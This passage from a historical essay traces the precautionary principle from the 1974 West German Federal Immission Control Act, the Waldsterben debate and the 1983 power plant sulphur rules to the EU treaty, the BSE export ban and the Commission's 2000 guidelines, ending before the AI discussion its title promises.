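# The precautionary principle from West German environmental law to the EU and its AI rules

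## The 1974 Federal Immission Control Act and the idea of precaution

The precautionary principle (in German *Vorsorgeprinzip*) holds that a state may, and sometimes must, act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proven what causes it. It took legal form in West German environmental law in the 1970s and spread from there to the EU treaties and to arguments about how Europe should govern new technologies, including artificial intelligence. The German origin matters because West German lawmakers tied the principle to permits for factories and power stations, so we can see what the state had to know before it acted and how far it could go. *Vorsorge* is also broader than the English "precaution" because it includes providing for the future, as people do when they save for old age.

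### Danger prevention and its limits

German authorities had long worked with an older rule, danger prevention (*Gefahrenabwehr*). In this legal sense, a danger exists when a situation is sufficiently likely to harm something the law protects if left to run its course. As a rule, the police could intervene only when such a danger existed. In 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court struck down a Berlin police ordinance that limited building heights to protect the view of a monument on the Kreuzberg hill. The court held that the police had power to ward off dangers but no general power to promote welfare. The same approach applied to factories. In its first report on air pollution and noise, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 1978) wrote that the state had at first treated the whole field as trade law, and so as part of the law of public order and police.

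The danger prevention rule works well for a boiler that may burst, because an official can identify the source, the likely victim and the chain of events between them. An official can't do this for air pollution in an industrial country, where thousands of chimneys, stoves and exhaust pipes contribute, the effects may take years to appear, and hardly any single source crosses the threshold of danger on its own. In its environment programme of October 1971, the Bundesregierung (1971) conceded that there were large gaps in knowledge. Research had paid too little attention to long-term effects, low concentrations and the combined effects of harmful substances, and sometimes nobody could trace damage to an individual polluter. Under danger prevention, each of these gaps helps the polluter, because the authority has to show that harm is probable.

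### How a word became a principle

The 1971 programme was the first statement of environmental policy by any West German government. Interior minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher oversaw it with his state secretary Günter Hartkopf and the ministry official Peter Menke-Glückert. Genscher wrote in his introduction that environmental protection must not only react to damage but also prevent it through "Vorsorge und Planung" (precaution and planning). In the opening analysis, the drafters also used *Vorsorge* to mean providing for future generations, for whose sake society must never completely use up nature's capacity to absorb burdens. Here precaution means keeping a reserve rather than acting on uncertain evidence, and German lawyers have since drawn on both meanings. The programme also contains an early example of uncertain evidence. Its drafters noted that rising carbon dioxide had so far shifted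 the atmosphere's heat balance only slightly, and concluded that someone had to monitor whether further increases would change the climate.

In the ten theses that sum up the programme, the government named only one principle, the *Verursacherprinzip* (the polluter pays), and it gave that principle its own chapter in the policy half of the document. Cooperation and precaution appear in the document as ideas, but they are not named as principles. Later accounts tend to obscure this difference. *Wie Umweltschutz vor 50 Jahren begann* (von Koller, 2021), a retrospective on the programme, retells Genscher's sentence about precaution and planning and puts the label "Vorsorgeprinzip" beside it. The sentence dates from 1971, but the label seems to have been added later.

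The idea of precaution dates from 1971, and its name was in use by March 1974. The *Umweltgutachten 1974*, a report by the Rat von Sachverständigen für Umweltfragen, listed the "consistent application of the Vorsorgeprinzip" among its strategies for clean air, alongside limits on emissions and immissions. The Rat was a council of twelve experts set up by the interior ministry to review the state of the environment regularly. Its chairman signed the report's foreword in the same month the new air pollution law was dated. In its 1976 environment report, the government made precaution one of three official guiding principles, with polluter-pays and cooperation. The government's 1978 definition went beyond the older rule of warding off threatening dangers and removing damage. Under this definition, environmental policy also requires people to protect the natural foundations of life and use them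 sparingly.

### Section 5 of the Act

A constitutional amendment first gave the federation the power to legislate on clean air and noise. The federal parliament, the Bundestag, had the bill for the Federal Immission Control Act (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*) on its agenda in January 1974 (Deutscher Bundestag, 1974). The Act is dated 15 March 1974 and came into force on 1 April.

The Act's whole scheme depends on the concept of immission, which is the pollution that reaches people, animals, plants or buildings, as distinct from emission, which is what leaves the chimney. Immission at a given place also depends on wind, distance, chimney height and all the other chimneys, so a plant can emit a great deal and still cause little immission nearby.

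Section 5 sets out the duties of operators whose plants need a permit because they are especially liable to cause harm. The federal government lists these plants by ordinance. Under no. 1, the operator must build and run the plant so that it cannot cause harmful environmental effects or other dangers, considerable disadvantages or considerable nuisances for the public and the neighbourhood. The Act defines harmful environmental effects as immissions which by their kind, extent or duration are apt to cause such dangers, disadvantages or nuisances. No. 1 reaches somewhat further than police law because a considerable nuisance is enough. For air pollution, however, the duty still depends on the pollution that reaches the public and the neighbourhood.

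No. 2 contains the new duty. The operator must ensure that "Vorsorge gegen schädliche Umwelteinwirkungen getroffen wird" (precaution is taken against harmful environmental effects), "insbesondere durch die dem Stand der Technik entsprechenden Maßnahmen zur Emissionsbegrenzung" (in particular through measures to limit emissions that match the state of the art). The standard therefore concerns what a plant emits rather than the effects on its neighbours, and its content comes more from engineers than from doctors. The Act defines the state of the art (*Stand der Technik*) as the level of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods at which the practical suitability of a measure for limiting emissions appears assured. Officials are to give most weight to comparable techniques that have already worked in operation.

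The official reasons for this combine foresight with economics. In section 1 the legislature gave the Act two purposes: to protect people, animals, plants and property from harmful effects, and to prevent such effects from arising. No. 2 serves the second purpose. In 1978 the federal government wrote that the Act had made precaution a binding aim beyond protection. Its rules were meant to make use of the technical level industry had reached and to raise that level. The government also wanted the same technical requirements across the country, so that no firm would gain an advantage from a lenient region.

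An applicant for a permit files drawings and explanations. The authority announces the project, makes the papers available for public inspection for two months, discusses objections with those who raised them, and decides. Under section 6 it must grant the permit if it is certain that the operator will fulfil the duties of section 5 and if no other public law stands in the way. General unease is therefore no ground for refusal, and an applicant who meets the conditions has a right to build, but the applicant must supply the papers that make compliance certain. Section 5 no. 2 applies even if nobody has shown that the particular plant's smoke will make anyone ill. Officials took the actual figures from the *TA Luft*, the technical guidelines on air of August 1974.

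### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the limit for sulphur dioxide in the air where people live is 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and the air in a village already contains 60. A new coal-fired plant emits gas containing 2,000 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, which raises the level in the village air by 15 micrograms, to 75.

Under no. 1 the authority cannot demand anything more, because 75 is within the limit. If the air had already held 90, the total would be 105, and the authority would have to require changes or refuse the permit. The operator could then propose a taller chimney, which would spread the smoke more widely and add 8 micrograms to the village's air instead of 15. The total would fall to 98 and the plant would comply, though it would emit as much sulphur as before.

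Under no. 2, the figure of 75 is not decisive. If comparable plants have run for some years with scrubbers that bring the gas down to 400 milligrams, the authority can demand 400 here too. This cuts the emission by four fifths and the village's extra burden from 15 micrograms to 3. A taller chimney would not help the operator comply, because the limit applies to the gas that leaves the plant. The authority cannot demand the 100 milligrams that a laboratory has reached on a test rig, since no one has shown that the technique works in practice. It also cannot impose a cost out of all proportion to the benefit. German authorities are bound here, as elsewhere, by proportionality, the requirement that a measure be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim.

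The scrubbers in the example were a generous assumption for the time. In the mid-1970s no large West German furnace had a desulphurisation unit in operation, and experts still disagreed widely about the cost. A duty that follows proven technique is weak because somebody has to build the first plant, and operators who wait also delay the standard that would apply to them.

German courts let neighbours sue when a permit violates no. 1, but they have generally refused such suits under no. 2, reasoning that precaution serves the public at large rather than any identifiable person. Enforcement of no. 2 therefore depends on the authorities.

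### Danger, risk and residual risk

Lawyers came to divide these duties into three levels. The first is danger, where harm is sufficiently probable and the state must prevent it. The required probability falls as the possible harm grows, so even a small chance of a catastrophe can count as a danger. The second level is risk, where the harm is too improbable, or knowledge of it too uncertain, to count as a danger. Here the state can demand risk precaution (*Risikovorsorge*), within the bounds of proportionality. The third is residual risk, which remains after these measures and which everyone has to accept. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this third level in its 1978 decision on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It reasoned that demanding absolute safety would rule out almost any state approval of technology, and that citizens must bear uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical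 reason.

The best-known statement about the middle step comes from the Federal Administrative Court's judgment of 19 December 1985 on the nuclear power station planned at Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine. Opponents of the plant had challenged its permit. The court held that authorities must consider both the harms that known causal laws predict and possible harms that they cannot rule out because science can't yet confirm or deny the causal link. Cases of the second kind involve only a suspicion of danger.

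This is nearly the modern form of the principle, in which gaps in knowledge are a reason to investigate further. Two things limit how much one can conclude from the ruling. First, the court was interpreting the Atomic Energy Act, whose standard is the state of science and technology, which is stricter than the state of the art. The 1974 Act expressly leaves nuclear hazards to the Atomic Energy Act. Second, although the court required the authorities to take uncertain harms into account, it largely let them decide how much weight to give those harms, and it upheld the permit against its opponents.

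### The record in the 1970s

Critics often say that precaution under the Act stayed weak for most of its first decade, and the government's own account supports much of this. In July 1978 the federal government reported to parliament that the rules were only gradually beginning to take hold. Its report relied partly on a 1977 study by social researchers at the University of Cologne, who had interviewed staff of the enforcement agencies. New plants caused the least trouble because their operators needed a permit and so could seldom avoid the authority.

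To tighten the terms for a plant already running, the authority needed a subsequent order under section 17, which it could issue only if the improvement was technically feasible and economically reasonable, both for that operator and for plants of that type. These proceedings could take years. Many officials preferred to negotiate a clean-up with the operator, and the Cologne researchers could not tell whether these deals reduced emissions more or less than formal orders would have. In May 1984 the Bundesrat, the upper house, was still proposing to amend the Act on this point in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes (Anlagensanierung)* (1984), a bill on upgrading plants.

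In the interviews, most agencies said they thought their inspections were too infrequent and that they often depended on complaints from residents to find violations. People complain about pollution they can see or smell, so pollution that nobody notices, some of it especially dangerous, was unlikely to be detected. The duty of precaution exists for exactly this kind of pollution. The study records what officials thought and contains no measurements of emissions, so it cannot show how much pollution went undetected. The same officials considered the Act's legal tools sound. The Rat von Sachverständigen für Umweltfragen had already warned in 1974 of an enforcement deficit in the lower levels of administration and recommended giving environmental associations the right to sue.

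The oil crisis ended a long run of growth just as the Act came into force, and critics accused environmental policy of holding back the recovery. The government maintained that the new rules had not overburdened industry, but a bill that the two governing parties introduced in December 1975 shows the pressure (Deutscher Bundestag, 1975). A transitional rule in the *TA Luft* allowed higher immission values until 4 September 1978, and the parties wanted certain plants to benefit from it even if they started up after that date.

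A dispute over a coal power station at Voerde, on the lower Rhine, had the same effect. Neighbours won in two courts, and the reasoning of the higher one, in Münster, cast doubt on the immission values of the *TA Luft* as a whole. Industry complained that it could no longer plan investments. In November 1977 the cabinet resolved to make permits more secure, and in February 1978 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the Münster judgment and dismissed the suit. Much of the government's effort in these years thus went into making the immission limits, which fall under no. 1, dependable for investors.

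Tall chimneys suited that emphasis because they lowered pollution readings near the plant, as in the example above, and sent the sulphur elsewhere. By 1978 the federal government was supporting a United Nations programme to monitor how far air pollutants travel across borders. By the government's account, an expert hearing that February sharply raised, for the first time, the question of whether the limits protected animals and plants. In response, its draft amendment would protect human health in heavily polluted areas but otherwise make room for industry, while in cleaner rural areas it would also protect existing plants and animals.

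The Act did allow no. 2 to be tightened without a new statute. The meaning of terms such as "state of the art" changes as technology advances, and section 7 allowed the government to set binding emission limits by ordinance. The biggest gap was in the rules for large furnaces. By 1978 the interior ministry had drafted an ordinance for them that covered desulphurisation at power stations, but it became law only in 1983, after West Germans had begun to fear for their forests.

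## Forest damage and the power plant rules of 1983

Foresters had known for centuries that smoke kills trees. Around smelters, brickworks and soda factories, trees died in the path of the smoke, so the source was obvious. By 1870 chemists had identified sulphur dioxide as a main cause. This knowledge led to little action, according to *Waldschäden und Luftverunreinigungen* (1983), a special report by the expert council Rat von Sachverständigen für Umweltfragen. West Germans accepted the damage as a consequence of industry, and foresters in the Ruhr largely gave up conifers and tried hardier trees such as the North American red oak.

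The damage that appeared from the mid-1970s did not fit this pattern. Firs and spruces were becoming diseased in the Black Forest, the Bavarian Forest, the Fichtelgebirge and the Harz. These forests were far from large chimneys and grew on both rich and poor soils, and all showed symptoms at nearly the same time.

In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and two colleagues offered an explanation for the forest damage, based on long measurements in the Solling hills. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides turn into acids in the air, and rain carries the acids into the soil. The acids make the soil worse for growth and release metals that harm plants, until the weakened trees succumb to disease or further pollution. If this was right, a power station could injure a forest hundreds of kilometres away, and the tall chimneys of the 1970s had made matters worse. However, a large Norwegian research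 programme from 1972 to 1980 found that acid rain had emptied lakes of fish but could not show that it had harmed forests.

In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* put the dying forest on its cover and reported Ulrich's forecast that the first large forests would be dead within five years. *Waldsterben* ("forest death") soon became the name for the problem. Also that November, the federal and state environment ministers set up a working group to establish how much forest was damaged and what part air pollution played.

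### Counting sick trees

The West German government's *Forschungen zu Ursachen der Waldschäden* (1985), an answer to questions from the governing parties in parliament, put the damaged share of the forest area at 34% in 1983, 50% in 1984 and 52% in 1985. The 1983 figure was about four times that of 1982.

Survey teams got these numbers by looking at the crowns of trees and estimating how many needles or leaves were missing and how many had turned yellow. They then sorted the trees into classes. A tree entered class 1, "weak damage", once it had lost more than about a tenth of its foliage. The government called this class a warning stage, and it made up nearly two thirds of the damaged area in 1985. Only 19% of the forest showed medium or severe damage, a little under two percentage points more than in 1984.

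The surveyors also changed their method in 1984, when they began using a statistical sample across the whole country with a dense grid of survey points. In March 1983 the expert council was still asking the state forest administrations to follow uniform guidelines. Some of the jump from 34% to 50% may therefore come from better counting, but nobody can say how much. The government estimated that the sampling error in the later figures was usually no more than 5% for a forest region, but it did not know how large the error from judging foliage by eye was. The states trained the survey teams and sent inspectors to check their work. Nearly every state also took infrared photographs from aircraft, which generally agreed with the results on the ground. These checks make it likely that the crowns were thin, but they can't establish that trees with thin crowns were dying.

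### What the experts concluded in March 1983

The expert council distinguished three kinds of forest damage. The first was smoke damage near the source of the pollution, which was long known and undisputed. The second, farther away, was familiar damage from frost, drought and pests, which pollution could make worse. The third was new, and foresters could not explain its symptoms from experience.

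The council's judgment on this third kind had two parts, but later quotations often included only one. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Umsetzung der Empfehlungen des Rates von Sachverständigen für Umweltfragen* (1985) reprints a passage containing the first part, that everything indicated the new damage would not exist without air pollution and that all plausible explanations involved at least one pollutant. The second part was that how much of the damage pollution had caused remained open. Elsewhere in its own report, the council went further and conceded that it had no generally convincing answer to how far air pollution was the cause, as open questions had increased faster than answers during its work.

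The council also doubted the popular explanation that blamed acid rain. The rain could not have changed the soil suddenly and in all the affected regions at once, since sick trees stood on well-buffered soil right beside poor soil. Ozone, which forms from nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons in sunlight, was a serious candidate, but there were few measurements. Drought in 1976 and a sudden frost at New Year 1979 had contributed but did not explain all the damage.

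Even so, the Rat von Sachverständigen für Umweltfragen supported steep cuts in sulphur. It based its case on harm that could already be demonstrated: smoke damage to nearby forests, effects on health, and the decay of buildings and monuments. The possible link to the new forest damage was an additional reason. The council warned that if politicians sold the cuts as a cure for *Waldsterben* and the diagnosis later proved wrong, the claim would backfire and put the credibility of clean air policy at risk.

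The council also said that, under the precautionary principle, the state could demand lower emissions once there were objective indications that a pollutant might do harm, alone or with other factors. A plausible suspicion was enough, and the authorities did not have to wait until they knew the chain of cause and effect. But the council thought the planned cut of less than a third would have been too small if science had shown that sulphur dioxide was the main cause of the damage and that the damage fell in step with emissions.

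### The ordinance

The Large Combustion Plant Ordinance (*Großfeuerungsanlagen-Verordnung*) came into force on 1 July 1983. It covered furnaces with a heat input above 50 megawatts, or 100 for gas, which included nearly all power stations that burned coal or oil. It was based on the duty of precaution in section 5 no. 2 of the 1974 Act, which officials could now enforce through fixed numerical limits. An operator therefore could not avoid the limits by arguing that its own plant harmed no forest.

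Sulphur dioxide was the main target. West German sources emitted between about 3.5 and 3.9 million tonnes a year from 1966 to 1980, with little change in the total even though energy use grew by half. The share from power stations and district heating plants rose from 42% in 1966 to 60% in 1980, and these plants released most of their sulphur dioxide through tall chimneys.

The ordinance limited plants above 300 megawatts to 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of flue gas, and they could release no more than 15% of the fuel's sulphur. Plants between 100 and 300 megawatts could release up to 40%, with a ceiling of 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre. The smallest plants had to meet only that ceiling, which they could do by burning coal of average quality.

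The 400-milligram limit had an engineering reason. A scrubber washes the gas with a wet lime mixture and cools it, and gas that is too cool condenses in the chimney. Operators had therefore cleaned only part of the gas and mixed it with hot, uncleaned gas to keep the temperature up. With more sulphurous coal, this method could reach only about 650 milligrams. To reach 400, they had to wash all the gas and then reheat it with a heat exchanger or release it through the cooling tower. The percentage rule also meant that a large plant could not comply just by buying low-sulphur coal.

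Existing plants produced most of the sulphur, so the effect of the rules depended on them. Owners of old plants above 300 megawatts had until 1 July 1984 to commit to a limited remaining period of use. Otherwise, they had to install scrubbers by 1988. *Energiewirtschaftliche Gesamtsituation*, Voß and Wartmann's April 1984 survey of the energy industry, forecast that utilities would fit scrubbers to almost 80% of their coal-fired plants and close the rest. It estimated the investment at about 15 billion marks by 1988.

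That was well above the figure the expert council had cited a year earlier, which was 6 to 10 billion marks plus running costs of 3 billion a year. The council had called these sums proportionate because sulphur dioxide did about 4 billion marks' worth of damage to buildings every year. But the government then aimed only to cut emissions from 3.5 to 2.5 million tonnes. If damage fell in the same proportion, owners of buildings would save little more than 1 billion a year. The rest of the benefit had to come from health, forests and other goods that the council admitted it could hardly price.

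### Too strict, or not strict enough?

Power companies had fought desulphurisation for years, arguing that it was expensive and that the link between emissions and forest damage was unproven. Environmental groups complained that the ordinance required less than was technically possible and allowed too many exemptions. The trade unions shared much of the environmental groups' criticism. The trade union federation DGB's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zum Thema „Waldsterben und Luftverunreinigungen"* (1983) criticised the ordinance as too slow, especially on old plants, and proposed considering a temporary charge on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

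The expert council defended the limits for large new plants but wanted to lower the threshold from 50 megawatts towards 10, because many smaller plants had chimneys of 80 to 100 metres and often stood closer to the damaged forests. It also saw no need for a draft clause that let plants of up to 200 megawatts exceed their limit when suitable coal was scarce.

The council worried most that operators would go to court over the rules for old plants, and the legal basis was weak. Section 17 of the Act still required improvements to licensed plants to be economically reasonable. Nobody had settled what that meant, and a government ordinance cannot override a statute. The choice between installing a scrubber and accepting a fixed remaining life was also new to German administrative law. The council therefore urged parliament to amend the Act itself. In June 1985, the Bundestag replaced economic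 reasonableness with the constitutional test of proportionality. Operators could still object that an order was excessive, but the authority could now weigh the cost against the amount and danger of the emissions.

### The court and the guidelines

By then the Federal Administrative Court had held, in its judgment of 17 February 1984 (7 C 8.82), that the duty of precaution covers pollution that nobody can trace from one chimney to one forest. German lawyers cite the ruling just as much for the limits it set on that duty. Precaution has to be proportionate to the potential risk of the pollution it is meant to prevent. Because one plant's share in long-range pollution is too small to judge by itself, the state also needs a long-term plan that it applies uniformly to all comparable plants. The court regarded the ordinance as such a plan, so an official could not single out one power station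 and demand more from it out of concern for distant forests.

In September 1986 the federal government explained how it understood precaution in guidelines on reducing harmful substances, which parliament had requested in February 1984. The guidelines divided the principle into three layers (Bundesregierung 1986). Danger prevention and risk precaution kept the meanings lawyers had already given them, and for risk precaution the government quoted the Wyhl judgment of December 1985. The third layer, provision for the future (*Zukunftsvorsorge*), went beyond both and held that the state should shape production and ways of life so that later generations keep room to develop. The guidelines thus made the old double meaning of *Vorsorge* official policy.

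The government derived from the principle a duty to minimise risk, which required the state to keep the risks from substances released into the environment as low as possible. Taken literally, this duty has no limit, since almost any emission can be reduced further. Proportionality limited it by requiring that the economic and other costs of a measure bear a fair relation to the environmental quality it could preserve or restore. The duty also implied regular revision, so the government refused to fix emission values permanently and promised to review them at intervals as science and technology advanced. It wrote that the forest damage had shown its instruments for observing and forecasting to be inadequate, and it planned a permanent network of observation plots.

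The guidelines distinguished between precaution as a political principle and as a legal one. As a political principle, it covers all three layers and directs the government's own programmes. The legal principle needs a statute that spells out what it requires in a given field. An authority could not refuse a permit by citing the needs of future generations unless a law gave it the power to do so.

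### Why Bonn acted

The dates only partly support the usual explanation, that the rules came from public fear and the Greens. Officials had been working on the ordinance since 1977, and a cabinet of Social Democrats and Free Democrats chose the limit of 400 milligrams on 1 September 1982. Helmut Kohl's new government approved a stricter draft in February 1983. Both decisions came before the Greens first entered the Bundestag in the election of 6 March 1983, although the party already sat in several state parliaments and was taking votes from the older parties.

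Fear of forest damage explains why the limit was so strict. Before September 1982 the ministries had generally agreed on a limit of 650 milligrams, and the drop to 400 came as a surprise. The Rat von Sachverständigen für Umweltfragen thought that environmental policymakers could hardly have resisted the press campaign, which mainly blamed power stations and ignored the uncertainty of the diagnosis.

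In *The Precautionary Principle in Germany: Enabling Government* (1994), the political scientist Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen instead emphasised precaution's role in enabling the state to intervene and push industry to modernise. Much in the documents fits her reading. The government wanted its 1986 guidelines to spur firms to develop cleaner technology, and it expected the structure of production to change as a result. The unions hoped for jobs and exports. The ordinance was also written so that power stations could go on burning German coal, which suited a government committed to supporting the mines.

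Her thesis explains the timing less well. The duty of precaution had been law since 1974, but in nine years it had not led to scrubbers on the country's power stations. Utilities did not ask for modernisation either, and they resisted the bill for as long as they could. It seems most likely that alarm about the forests gave ministers the political strength to use a principle and drafts they already had. Without section 5 no. 2, they would still have faced demands for proof that each plant was causing damage.

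### The forests that did not die

The predicted general collapse of the forests did not happen. In later surveys, the share of trees with clearly thinned crowns fluctuated between roughly a sixth and a third until the droughts that began in 2018.

Several forest scientists concluded that there had been no general decline. Otto Kandler and John Innes, in *Air Pollution and Forest Decline in Central Europe* (1995), argued that the evidence did not support a large-scale decline driven by pollution, and that regional problems had separate causes. Heinrich Spiecker and colleagues, in *Growth Trends in European Forests* (1996), found that many European forests were growing faster than before, which is hard to reconcile with widespread sickness. The historians Frank Uekötter and Jens Hohensee included the case in a 2004 book on the history of false ecological alarms.

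The timing also makes it less likely that the ordinance saved the forests. The damage figures levelled off in 1985, before most of the scrubbers were running, and Ulrich's five years ended in 1986, two years before the deadline for old plants. Sulphur levels are another reason for doubt. The expert council considered annual averages above 50 micrograms per cubic metre worrying for spruce, and thought 20 to 50 was enough to slow its growth. It believed that many remote forests had already reached 50, but two years later the federal government reported only 7 to 30 for rural areas.

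Those who think the measures averted the worst can cite East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where industry burned sulphurous coal with little restraint and whole stands of forest died. The historian Martin Bemmann, in *Beschädigte Vegetation und sterbender Wald* (2012), traces German disputes over smoke-damaged forests back to 1893, so the press did not invent the danger. Soil research also confirmed part of Ulrich's theory. Acid deposition had washed nutrients out of many forest soils, and on poor mountain sites a shortage of magnesium turned spruce needles yellow. Foresters could often cure this with fertiliser or magnesium-rich lime, which suggests that the damage was real but more limited than the headlines claimed.

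The forecast of rapid forest death was wrong, and the ordinance is not the reason the forests survived. Nobody can observe whether another thirty years of emissions at 3.5 million tonnes a year would have done grave harm, because emissions did not continue at that level. Much higher concentrations killed trees across the border, and the soil findings make slower damage at West German levels plausible.

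West German sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen to roughly 1 million tonnes a year by around 1990, according to the inventories of the federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The reduction was more than twice the cut of 1 million tonnes that ministers had aimed for in early 1983. Scrubbers accounted for most of it, though nuclear power and declining use of heavy oil helped. The policy also had an effect abroad. The government hosted a conference in Munich in 1984, and in July 1985, 21 states signed a protocol in Helsinki to reduce their sulphur emissions or the flows across their borders by at least 30%.

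The drop in sulphur gave people cleaner air, slowed the decay of stone and metal, and greatly reduced the acid falling on forests and lakes. The council had argued in 1983 that such benefits would justify the cuts even if the forests turned out to need smaller ones. Forest soils have recovered slowly because they store acid for decades and because nitrogen from traffic and farming declined much less than sulphur. German foresters still spread lime from helicopters.

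## The EU treaty article and the Commission's 2000 Communication

### From the North Sea to the treaty

Other governments first took up the German idea in talks about the sea. In the autumn of 1984, West Germany hosted a conference in Bremen on North Sea pollution, attended by ministers from eight states and a member of the European Commission. According to the Caribbean Environment Programme's account of the principle's origins, regulators had traditionally relied on the sea's capacity to absorb waste, but the water kept getting worse. In the Bremen declaration of the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea (1984), the ministers did not mention precaution by name, but they reasoned that because damage to the sea can be irreversible, or slow and expensive to repair, states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects before taking action".

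Later texts copied their wording from the second conference, held in London in November 1987. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (1987), the ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They called this the principle of precautionary action and applied it to substances that are toxic, persist and build up in living things. Factories were to cut these discharges at source with the best available technology, much as section 5 no. 2 of the 1974 Act required for chimney emissions. The ministers also kept quality targets for the water, which correspond to the immission side of German law.

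The ministers went further on dumping and reversed the burden of proof. From January 1989, as a matter of principle, nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and it had been shown to the competent international organisations that the material posed no risk. At the third conference, the ministers used the term "precautionary principle" in their *Hague Declaration* (1990).

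The second route was legislation on power stations. In December 1983, a few months after West Germany adopted its ordinance on large furnaces, the European Commission proposed a similar law for the whole Community. West Germany pushed for it, partly because its utilities now had costs that utilities in neighbouring countries did not. After almost five years of negotiations, the directive of November 1988 (88/609/EEC) adopted the German threshold of 50 megawatts and, for the largest new coal plants, the German limit of 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of flue gas. For old plants, governments agreed only on national ceilings. West Germany had to cut emissions from these plants by 70% between 1980 and 2003 and Britain by 60%, while Greece, Ireland and Portugal could increase theirs.

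The Single European Act of 1986 gave the Community its first express powers over the environment. Article 130r, which it added to the treaty, required Community action to follow the principles that preventive action should be taken, that damage should be corrected at source and that the polluter should pay. Prevention deals with known harms. For example, leaking tanks are known to poison groundwater, so the law requires a second wall around a tank before it leaks. The Maastricht Treaty, which governments signed in February 1992, put the precautionary principle at the head of this list and kept preventive action beside it. The article later became Article 174 and is now Article 191. It has never defined the precautionary principle, but since 1986 it has required the Community to take account of the available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting.

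The evidence of German influence is good for the directive, since the dates and numbers match, and fairly good for the North Sea declarations. *The Precautionary Principle in the International Arena* reports that most commentators trace the principle to Germany in the mid-1970s and credit Germany with introducing the idea at the North Sea conferences, but the declarations do not record who proposed which sentence. For the treaty article, the evidence is mostly circumstantial. By 1992 six of the twelve member states had signed the North Sea declarations, and negotiators could also have drawn on other texts. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) traces international recognition of the principle to the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982.

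The principle narrowed as it moved from West German to EU law. The broad German definition of the 1970s, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency later quoted, was about using natural resources with care and didn't mention proof or causal links. The West German government's 1986 guidelines still had room for this kind of provision for the future. The London ministers, by contrast, tied precaution to incomplete evidence, and most later definitions did the same. The German version of the treaty still uses the word *Vorsorge*, but in Brussels and Luxembourg the main question became what an authority may do when scientists can't yet say whether something is harmful. Section 5 no. 2 had also imposed a standing duty on every plant of a given type, whereas the European principle came to apply mostly to individual decisions about individual products.

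### Mad cow disease

The first major test concerned food. British vets first detected bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle and probably came from feed that contained the remains of infected sheep. Britain banned such feed for cattle in 1988 and in 1989 banned the sale of the organs most likely to carry the infection. On 20 March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE, but without a credible alternative they thought exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation.

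The EU's veterinary scientists met two days later and concluded that the data did not prove BSE could pass to humans. They recommended tighter rules on boning meat and on feed. On 27 March the Commission went further and banned all exports of British cattle, beef and derived products, including to countries outside the EU.

The British government and the National Farmers' Union challenged the ban. They argued that existing controls were adequate, that sealing off a country makes no sense for a disease that isn't contagious, and that certificates for meat from healthy herds would have been enough. The farmers also suspected that the Commission mainly wanted to calm consumers. On 5 May 1998 the Court of Justice upheld the ban in two parallel judgments, *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998) and *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998).

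The central sentence, which is the same in both judgments, allows the institutions to act where the existence or size of a risk to human health is uncertain, without waiting "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". To justify applying this to beef, the judges pointed out that protecting human health is also an aim of the treaty's environment article, and that environmental requirements must form part of other Community policies. Oddly, they cited the article's words on preventive action but not the adjacent words on precaution. Later courts and the Commission nonetheless treated these judgments as the foundation of the precautionary principle in health law.

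The Court of Justice also examined whether the ban was proportionate. Because the Commission had wide discretion, the judges would annul the ban only if it was manifestly inappropriate. They relied on the fact that Britain had no system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, so nobody could be sure that a calf's mother had been healthy. They also noted that inspectors had begun unannounced visits to slaughterhouses only in May 1995 and had found many breaking the rules. The ban was also temporary by its own terms, and the Commission had promised to review it after further study. The Commission had already lifted the ban on bull semen after the veterinary committee gave an opinion.

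Scientists now accept that BSE caused the new human disease. Fewer than 200 people in Britain are known to have died of it, far below the worst forecasts of the 1990s.

### Why the Commission wrote guidelines

By 1999 the principle was in the treaty and the Court had supported it, but nobody had laid down when to use it. Doing so became urgent partly because the public had lost trust after BSE and the 1999 discovery of dioxins in Belgian chicken and eggs. In its press release *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), the Commission acknowledged that recent events had undermined confidence in public decisions.

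The other was a trade dispute. The Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the Community had not based it on a proper risk assessment, and held that precaution did not remove that duty. From July 1999 the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on about 117 million dollars' worth of European goods a year. Parts of the ruling still helped the Commission. The Appellate Body accepted that each member may choose its own level of protection and that a risk assessment need not be numerical. WTO rules on food safety also allow provisional measures where evidence is insufficient, as long as the country looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

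In April 1999 the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, asked the Commission for "clear and effective guidelines". The Commission adopted them on 2 February 2000. They are not binding, and the Commission described them as a contribution to a continuing debate.

### The two preconditions and the decision to act

Before officials invoke the precautionary principle, someone must have identified a potentially harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon. Scientists must then have evaluated the available data as completely as possible and found that they can't determine the risk with sufficient certainty. A full assessment has four parts: what could do harm, how severe the harm is at a given dose, how many people or animals are exposed, and what overall risk follows. Any of these parts may have gaps. Officials should also consider a minority scientific view if its supporters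 have a credible reputation.

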